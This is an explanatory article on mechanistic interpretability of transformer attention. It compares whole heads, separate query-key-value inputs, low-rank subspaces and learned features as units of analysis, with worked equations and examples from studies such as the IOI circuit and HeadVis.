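# The unit of analysis inside attention: whole heads, query-key-value paths, subspaces and features

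## How an attention head works and the ways to divide it

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a score for every token that might come next. It alternates between multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately, and attention layers, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

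Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network carries out by studying its weights and internal values. Researchers who try this on a transformer first have to divide it into parts, and they can divide an attention layer in many ways. The obvious part is the head, but they can also study a single input to a head, a few directions inside it, or a unit that spans several heads and comes from a separate training procedure. Researchers disagree about which of these to use.

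### One head, step by step

Most later work uses the algebra from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' 2021 Anthropic paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, but a head works in much the same way in a large model.

At every token position $i$, the model keeps a running vector $x_i$, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Its length $d$ ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A head works with much shorter vectors, whose length $d_{\text{head}}$ is often 64 or 128.

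For a destination position $i$ and the source positions $j$ up to and including $i$, the head does the following:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The result is the attention score $s_{ij}$.
3. It applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. These weights are the attention pattern.
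4. It multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and averages the values using the pattern as weights.
5. It multiplies that average by a matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to length $d$.

The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream at position $i$. Code usually joins the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it once by a matrix, which makes the heads look inseparable. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to summing each head's separate output, so it makes sense to talk about what one head contributed.

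The queries, keys and values are only stopping points along the way. Substituting them out leaves two equations:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same equations with the vectors written as rows, which reverses the order of the matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the part built on $W_{QK}$ the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends, and the part built on $W_{OV}$ the OV circuit, which sets what the head moves from there. Both matrices are $d$ by $d$, but their rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, so a head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream.

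*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Heads that help continue a repeated sequence in this way are called induction heads. Their QK circuit gives a high score to the pair formed by the second "Aunt" and the earlier "Sally", and their OV circuit copies information from that earlier position, which makes "Sally" more likely as the next token. The score is high partly because an earlier head has written, at the position of "Sally", that the token before it was "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues call this kind of dependence between heads composition, and it can occur through the later head's queries, keys or values.

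The separation between the two circuits can cause errors, because once the attention weight is fixed, a source token has the same effect on the output whatever the destination token is. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head in a one-layer model that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot represent the three words jointly.

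### What is linear and what is not

If the attention pattern is held fixed, the head's output is linear in the vectors it reads, so doubling $x_j$ doubles its contribution. Elhage and colleagues used this by running the model once to save every attention pattern, then running it again with the saved patterns forced into place. In their attention-only models, this makes the final scores over next tokens (the logits) a linear function of the input tokens, so a researcher can split the logits exactly into one contribution per path through the network.

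Softmax makes the attention weight on each source position depend on the scores of all the sources. Suppose a destination has three sources with scores 2, 0 and 0, so the first source gets a weight of about 0.79. If the second score rises to 2, the weight on the first source falls to about 0.47, although its own score has not changed. Fully explaining a score therefore does not explain the attention pattern, and Kamath and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

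The score has a simpler structure than the pattern because it is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. If $x_i$ is a sum of five pieces and $x_j$ is a sum of four, the score is a sum of twenty terms, one for each pairing. Much of the work on finer units uses this property.

Real models complicate these equations in two ways. First, a normalization step rescales the residual stream before each layer. Ferrando and colleagues explain that we can treat this step as a linear map plus a constant if we take the scale factor as given. Second, many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which is called rotary position embedding. The matrix in the middle of the score then becomes $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, where $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens, so the same two directions can raise the score at one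 distance and lower it at another.

### Circuits and patching

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's parts and connections that supposedly carries out some behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also require it to be sparse and to recover a large share of the full model's performance on the task. They acknowledge that this definition depends on the method, including how the researcher draws the graph. In most studies the nodes are heads and MLPs. An edge means that one node reads something another node wrote to the residual stream.

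The usual way to test a node or an edge is activation patching. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence (the clean run) and on a sentence that removes the clue, such as one with three different names (the corrupt run), and save the internal values from both. In the patch run, they feed in the clean sentence again but replace one head's output with its value from the corrupt run. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" collapses, the head was necessary for it. Patching from the clean run into the corrupt one tests whether restoring the head's output is enough to bring the preference back.

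Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that the effect of patching depends on what is swapped. Patching a node changes its output for every later component that reads it, including any side effects, while patching an edge changes that output for only one receiving component and so supports a narrower claim. Researchers can also patch whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

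All of these tests measure the effect of swapping the part the researcher chose, but they can't show on their own whether that part was a good choice.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most alternatives to architectural parts start from features. A feature is a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs and often describable in words, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Models seem to represent many more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions overlap, and reading individual coordinates doesn't recover them.

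A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. It encodes an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the same activation as a weighted sum of the directions that go with the nonzero ones. A transcoder has the same shape and a different target: it reads a layer's input and predicts that layer's output. For an MLP with input $x$,

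$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimizes the squared error between $\hat{y}$ and the MLP's true output, plus a penalty on the size of $z$ that keeps it sparse. Each feature then has two vectors, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) sets out: an encoder vector, which fixes what activates the feature, and a decoder vector, which fixes what it writes. These dictionaries are big. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

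Because a transcoder imitates a layer, it can replace that layer. *Circuit Tracing*, another Anthropic paper, replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. It then builds attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's output on one prompt. But transcoders work within one token position, so any influence between positions still passes through the original heads, with their attention patterns frozen. The graphs therefore don't explain why a head attended where it did.

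Unlike heads, learned parts can also misdescribe the model's computation. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a toy Boolean model whose true computation was known. The transcoders represented a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but not the steps that produced it. The post's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

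### The candidate units

Most of the proposals for dividing attention amount to expanding the two equations above in different places.

One can leave them as they are and treat the whole head as a unit. One can keep the head but record separately what reaches its query, key and value inputs. Or one can break up $W_{QK}$. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, and Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this with the singular value decomposition, a standard factorization that writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

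$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i^\top u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each piece pairs a query direction $u_k$ with a key direction $v_k$ and has a strength $\sigma_k$. Usually only a few pieces matter in a given instance of attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also looks for low-rank subspaces among queries and keys, but it recovers the subspace and rank of a particular feature.

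Kamath and colleagues leave the matrix whole and expand $x_i$ and $x_j$ into SAE features. The score becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for the bias and the SAE's reconstruction error. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) instead train a decomposition of the weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ into rank-one components. They decompose each matrix for all heads of a layer together, so a single component can span several heads.

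He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, suspect that one attention function can be spread over several heads. They train a new layer to reproduce the original layer's output rather than expand the equations. In the small model Pythia-160M, they replace a layer's 12 heads with about 6,000 sparse heads, each of which writes along one direction. The multi-token transcoder, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, is a more conservative design that keeps the original attention patterns and gives each learned feature its own weighted mix of them.

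| Unit | What a node is | What an edge is | Where the unit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | One attention head | Influence of the head's output on a later component | The architecture |
| Separate Q, K and V inputs | A head with three distinct inputs | Influence of an earlier component on one of those inputs | The architecture |
| Low-rank subspace | A head or MLP at one token position | What an earlier component writes along the few directions that affect a later head's attention | Factoring the weights or analysing activations, then estimating which directions matter |
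| Feature pair | An SAE feature at one token position | Influence of one feature on a later one, with a share for each head; feature pairs explain those heads' scores | Estimation, by training a dictionary |
| Learned attention feature | One unit of a trained substitute for the attention layer | Influence of that unit's output direction on later units | Estimation, by training the substitute |
| Weight component | One rank-one piece of a weight matrix | Influence of one piece on another; within a score, the term for a query piece and a key piece | Estimation, by training a decomposition of the weights |

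Whole heads have a real advantage as a unit of analysis because researchers don't have to estimate them, but papers disagree on whether they are the right size. *HydraHead* (2026) cites the best-known IOI circuit, which has 26 heads in seven functional classes, as proof that whole heads are fine-grained enough to capture complex computations. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) counters that a head can carry out several unrelated behaviours, in which case readers learn little from seeing a node labelled with that head.

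Two analysts who study the same model on the same prompts may find different interactions and make different claims if one works with whole heads and the other with something finer. Franco and colleagues traced IOI in several languages and found that the model reuses components across languages, but the low-dimensional signals between those components are often specific to one language. An analyst who counted components would therefore tend to report one shared mechanism, while one who counted signals would tend to report several.

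Two graphs can differ even when they don't disagree about the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the unit fixed and extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits had different edges, but in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. A comparison of units therefore has to establish whether the two explanations predict different results when someone intervenes on the model.

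## Treating the whole head as the unit

Researchers tracing a transformer's output through its attention layers most often treat each head as one node. They look at where the head attends, what the model loses without it, and how the head's output changes the scores of possible next tokens. They then give the head a name that sums up the results, such as "induction head" or "previous-token head".

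### Measuring one head

Tracing often starts with the attention pattern, because a person can read it directly. When a text contains repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. When there is nothing to copy, the head's attention still has to go somewhere, because softmax weights add up to one. According to the forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, it often goes to the first token of the text. Elhage and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the source's value vector, which is small at the positions where attention goes by default. They also warned that a head's pattern on a single passage is weak evidence of what the head does in general.

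An attention pattern doesn't show whether the model uses the head's output. To find out, researchers ablate the head: they replace its output with something uninformative and measure how much the model's predictions change. Zeros are the simplest replacement, but later layers may depend on the head's average output, so zeros can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They got noisy results from zeros, so they used the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that the head is carrying a name, but not which name.

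Ablating one head can also change the attention patterns of later heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a full ablation, which lets everything downstream change, from a pattern-preserving ablation, which freezes the attention patterns so that only the content moved by later heads can change. A head that mainly affects where a later head attends can look unimportant when the patterns are frozen.

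Redundancy can also hide how much a head contributes. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally write the correct name in the IOI task, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Ablation measures only the part of a head's contribution that the rest of the model can't replace, which may be much less than what the head normally does.

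Direct logit attribution measures what the head itself adds to the output. A model computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one row $w_t$ for each token $t$. Because a head's output is a term in that residual stream, a researcher can multiply it by the same matrix:

$$w_t^\top\, \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; w_t^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$$

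Apart from rescaling by the final normalization, this is the head's direct contribution to the logit of $t$, with a separate term for each source token. For the IOI task, using $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$ would show how much the head directly raises the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John".

This leaves out the head's effects through later layers. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps translate between English, French and German. It attends to the matching word in the other language, but it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right translation. They guess that later layers have to process its output first.

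### How heads get their names

Wang and colleagues combined these methods to name the heads in the IOI circuit. They first looked for heads with a strong direct effect on the choice between the two names, and three stood out: L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9). These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more strongly they wrote in its direction. To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed many names through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers therefore called these three "name mover heads".

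The label "induction head" has a more formal test. Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens and repeat the sequence four times. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on which words usually follow each other. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. The copying score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to compared with other tokens. An induction head scores high on both. For previous-token heads, they use ordinary text and average the attention from each token to the one immediately before it. Other researchers now assign such labels automatically. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues set thresholds on attention statistics.

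A head's label is also a hypothesis about how the head works. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported tests of two such labels in two-layer models without MLPs. His group replaced each head's attention with the attention its label predicts, then measured how much of the head's effect on the loss this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the effect. For the induction head, attending to exact matches or to the first token recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

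A head that passes a test for one behaviour may also have others. The translation head in the 40-layer model also counts as an induction head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, though its copying score is only 0.20. Another induction head in that model matches abstract patterns. When each line of a list pairs a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number for that combination, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found that two induction heads signal to later heads where the repeated name first appeared, rather than supplying the next word.

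*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the usual practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after it. This produces a list of separate labels with no account of how the heads relate to each other.

### The case for heads

Despite these problems, heads have some advantages that no learned unit has. The architecture defines the heads, so no training is needed to find them. Their outputs also add up exactly to the attention layer's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves a reconstruction error that may contain something important. Luger and colleagues hope to replace heads with better units but still study heads as a stand-in, partly because an arbitrary new decomposition might not match how the model works.

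There is also good evidence that heads specialize. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads devoted to particular grammatical relations emerge in BERT as training data grows. In a simplified model they could solve mathematically, specialization appears abruptly once there is enough data. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that labelled heads also recur across circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens shared a core of heads, which included every head they labelled as an induction head in Pythia-1B and seven of eight in Pythia-410M.

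Results from ablating labelled heads are more mixed. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. In Pythia-6.9B, however, on tasks with worked examples in the prompt, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy barely more than ablating random heads did. Removing heads that carry a compact representation of the task lowered it much more. At least one of those heads had a high induction score early in training and lost it later, so a head's label can depend on when in training it is measured.

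In a forum discussion, a co-author of the 2021 framework paper defended the labels. He thought that most heads labelled as induction heads at least primarily perform induction, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case, especially in large models. He based this on an informal look at the heads' behaviour on many random examples. He conceded that a software bug had caused errors in the paper's description of the induction heads in its two-layer model, and that it's hard to tell a head with one function from a head with one strong function and some weak ones. But he thought it was good enough for many purposes that a head mostly has one function, because its other functions would interfere only mildly with the circuit under study.

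He also distinguished a head that does several unrelated things from a head whose single function researchers have described badly. Suppose someone finds a neuron that responds to golden retrievers and later discovers that it responds to floppy ears on any dog. The neuron has only one function, and the first description was too narrow. When a head does more than its label suggests, either explanation is possible, and which one is right matters a great deal to whether the head is a good unit.

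### Testing the labels on ordinary text

Researchers call a head polysemantic if it performs several unrelated behaviours, and monosemantic if it performs just one. *Successor Heads* (2023) described a head, L12H0, that continues ordered series (such as "First" to "Second") and also completes acronyms. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used SAE features to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Only 14 looked as if they might be monosemantic, which suggests that about 90% are polysemantic. The researchers acknowledged that their method could miss a pattern linking features that look unrelated, so the true share of polysemantic heads may be lower. For one head, L10H2, they confirmed the result without SAEs. They built a dataset for each of its two apparent tasks and ablated every head in the layer in turn. Ablating L10H2 had the largest effect on both datasets.

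Ablation alone wouldn't have separated the two tasks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation can show that a polysemantic head is important without showing which of its functions makes it important.

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool released in May 2026, to examine heads across a broad sample of text rather than on one task. It shows the examples where a head attends most strongly and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs. It also uses QK attribution to split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They used HeadVis on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

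Some of these were induction heads. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely, for example across languages, antonyms or family relationships. One head matches rhymes. At the second token of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and raises the probability of a line break. Its OV circuit copies as an ordinary induction head's does, and only the rule for choosing where to attend is different. It can still fairly be called an induction head if the definition allows matching on features as well as tokens.

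#### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work had identified an early-layer head that helps compute the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it does three things:

- **Years.** The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from the second token to the first.
- **Split words.** It attends between the parts of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
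- **Newlines.** It attends from one line break to a previous one, which is the behaviour that gave it its name.

These could still have been one behaviour internally, since different tokens can produce similar activations. To check, the researchers took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. PCA isn't conclusive, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. But the clusters agreed with the patterns on individual tokens, and the researchers found few examples that fit none of the three behaviours, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

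Even so, they had not fully described the simplest behaviour. When they put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions on individual examples had revealed this cutoff. The attributions matched a feature for "1" with a feature for a particular three-digit ending. That is correct for each year they looked at, but it doesn't predict which years will produce strong attention.

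#### A head with a label that was too narrow

Researchers had previously studied another middle-layer head, labeled "answer selection", for its role in multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. This time PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the head attends to content the model has marked as relevant when the model is about to produce matching content, and then copies it. In a multiple-choice question, that content is the correct answer. The same pattern fits sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. The features involved differ in each case and are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head treats them as similar. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the year features of the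 line-width head, the nearest features were all about years.

Their best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, like the neuron for floppy ears. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test on every example. A template as loose as "attend to what is relevant" could cover many separate behaviours.

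#### A head that attends to the odd one out

Another mid-layer head attends mostly between the names of places, people and teams. From "Madrid" it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid. The researchers guessed that the head suppresses attention between things that belong together, and called this same-set suppression.

To test it, they generated 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all of them are in a certain country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. The geometry of the QK circuit explains why. After the researchers subtracted the averages, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have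 a positive similarity (+0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

On natural text the pattern is much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features at the "a". When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted each of 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This supports the idea that a matching country suppresses attention, but something else must explain why attention from "Ivory" is so much higher than from most other foreign countries. The researchers think they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

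Here the attention pattern shows a real head-level edge between "Ivory" and "a", but explaining that edge requires looking at the features at each end.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

In an MLP, a polysemantic neuron is a sign of superposition, meaning that the layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping combinations of neurons. This is because a neuron's output is a single number $a$ multiplied by a fixed vector $w$. A neuron that responds to both dogs and tax law writes $a\,w$ in either case, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two.

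Luger and colleagues point out that a head is different because it can write in many directions. For each source token it adds $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$, and $W_{OV}$ can have a rank of 64 or 128. A head could therefore write information about years in one set of directions and about split words in another, and later layers could distinguish the two without reading any other head's output. A head can also be polysemantic with superposition, if its behaviours share directions and other heads help distinguish them. The researchers haven't determined which is true of the line-width head.

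If there is no superposition, the head should split cleanly. Luger and colleagues suggest finding weights for three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original. Nobody had done this when they published. Splitting also wouldn't simplify the answer-selection head if it has one behaviour that needs many directions.

A harder problem for head-level analysis is that one function might be spread over several heads. In May 2026 Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example in a real language model, though in October Braun and colleagues reported that most of their learned query and key components have some weight in every head of a layer. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* shows that a function can be spread over heads in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where the correct computation is known. Some of the heads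 in these transformers looked uninterpretable individually but together carried out a precise computation.

### How well a head's average predicts its behaviour

HeadVis relies on people looking at examples one head at a time. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, September 2026) offers a numerical baseline for every head at once, measuring how much of a head's behaviour one could predict from averages over a large body of text.

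For each head, they measure $W_{st}$, the average attention that a token of type $s$ (such as "October") pays to a token of type $t$ when $t$ is present. They also measure $\mu_t$, the average vector that the head moves from tokens of type $t$. Leaving aside repeated tokens, the prediction for a context $X$ is

$$\hat{A}_{st} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}, \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_{t \in X} \hat{A}_{st}\, \mu_t .$$

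This "mean field" depends on which tokens are in the context but not on their order. A closely related version, averaged over all contexts, predicts an attention layer's mean output for each token type quite well. Across five models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen-3-14B, the cosine similarity between prediction and measurement averaged 0.78 to 0.87 after the researchers removed the shared offset.

Individual contexts are another matter. Adler and colleagues replaced every head's output with its mean-field prediction and measured the increase in loss:

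| Prompts | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | +2.36 | +2.36 |
| Repeated random tokens (induction) | +9.19 | +14.01 |
| Tasks with five worked examples | +9.90 | +18.02 |
| Random tokens without repeats | −0.82 | +2.00 |

On ordinary text, a loss increase of 2.36 makes the correct next token roughly ten times less likely, on a geometric average. The loss rises far more when the answer depends on a pattern in the prompt. However, Gemma's loss rises almost as much on unrepeated random tokens as on ordinary text, so some of the increase probably comes from the replacement itself rather than from removing useful context.

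Early in training, the replacement makes almost no difference. In three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the gap appeared only after about 128 training steps and grew as induction heads formed. Before that, the heads attended to each type of token roughly in proportion to how often it appeared, so there was little for a label to describe.

Adler and colleagues also ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how far their average output for each token type departs from the prediction. Without being given a task, the method placed three induction heads and five name movers or backup name movers in the top twenty. Previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, ranked near the bottom.

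Previous-token heads rank low even though they use context. In any one text, a previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on one position, while the mean field spreads it over every token present, so the prediction is poor. Over many texts the errors cancel, because the average reflects which tokens usually come before which. Someone who kept only the highest-ranked heads would therefore find the induction head but miss the previous-token head it needs to work.

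The ranking can also reveal heads that task-based studies missed. Five of the top twenty move information about absolute position, a role that Adler and colleagues had not found in earlier work. They offer tentative descriptions of four more, including L9H8, which seems to move the document's topic. In its eight most unusual outputs, the part that the mean field didn't predict matched the topic. They had no confident description of three others. The ranking gives each head one score, averaged over token types, so it can't show whether a high score comes from one behaviour or several.

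## Separating a head's query, key and value inputs

When each head is one node, the graph has a single edge from an earlier component to a later head. But the head reads the residual stream in three ways, and the earlier component's output can affect any of them. It can change the query, which determines what the head attends to from a given position. It can change the key at an earlier position, which determines how strongly that position attracts attention. Or it can change the value at that position, which determines what the head copies. Researchers can keep the head as one node and give each of these inputs its own edge without training anything.

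### Three kinds of composition

The forum post *formalizing composition* describes three kinds of composition between attention heads. An earlier head affects a later head's queries in Q-composition, its keys in K-composition and its values in V-composition. The same distinction applies when the earlier component is an MLP or the token embedding.

One way to write the split is to give each input its own copy of the residual stream:

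$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i^{Q})^\top W_{QK}\, x_j^{K}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) W_{OV}\, x_j^{V}$$

The three copies of the head's input are identical in an ordinary run, but a researcher can replace an earlier component's contribution to one copy and leave the other two unchanged.

V-composition is the easiest to analyse. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) shows that two heads joined through values act like one "virtual attention head". Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into one that attends two tokens back. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to anything this simple, because they change the later head's attention pattern.

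They also don't separate completely from each other. If an earlier component changes a query by $\delta q$ and a key by $\delta k$, their dot product changes by

$$(q + \delta q)\cdot(k + \delta k) - q \cdot k = \delta q \cdot k + q \cdot \delta k + \delta q \cdot \delta k.$$

The first term is the effect of the query edge, and the second is the effect of the key edge. The third appears only when both change, so it can't be attributed to either edge alone.

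Elhage and colleagues estimated composition from the weights, without running the model on any text. For K-composition between a head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, they computed

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They then subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shapes. The Q-composition score uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the V-composition score uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. In a two-layer model, they reported significant K-composition only, between one head that mostly attends to the previous token and several induction heads. The software bug mentioned earlier affected their diagram of these scores, but a separate ablation also suggested that V-composition mattered little in that model. A high score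 shows that one head can read what another writes, but not that this matters on a particular prompt. For that, researchers need to intervene on the model's activations.

### How a merged edge can hide two effects

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores 2 and 0, so softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are, for simplicity, the single numbers 1 and −1, the head's output is about 0.76.

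Suppose both the query and the values depend on an earlier component, and a researcher replaces that component's output with its output on a corrupt prompt. The corrupt query gives the two tokens equal scores, and the corrupt values are about 2.52 and −1.

| What the researcher corrupts | Attention weights | Values | Head's output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88, 0.12 | 1, −1 | 0.76 | |
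| Query only | 0.50, 0.50 | 1, −1 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Values only | 0.88, 0.12 | 2.52, −1 | 2.10 | +1.34 |
| Both | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.52, −1 | 0.76 | 0 |

With one merged edge, the researcher can compare only the first and last rows, and would conclude that the component has no effect on this head. They would find two large effects if the edges were separate. The effects cancel exactly only when the numbers are carefully chosen, but they can partially cancel without that.

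Treating the edges separately doesn't give a perfect account either, because the effect of each edge depends on the state of the other. The two individual changes add up to +0.58, while the joint change is zero. Corrupting the query lowers the output by 0.76 when the values are clean, but by 1.34 when they are already corrupt. A method that removes edges one at a time can therefore give different results depending on the order.

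### Path patching and the IOI circuit

The best-known use of separate inputs is in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John", the name that appears twice. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit works roughly by finding all the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the one that is left.

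They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which measures how one head (the sender) directly affects a chosen input of later heads (the receivers):

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the other version. Hold every other head at its original output and recompute the MLPs.
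3. Save what the receivers' chosen input, such as their queries, would have been in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the saved input in place, and let everything after it respond.
5. Measure how much the logit difference changed.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any influence that passes through a third head. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

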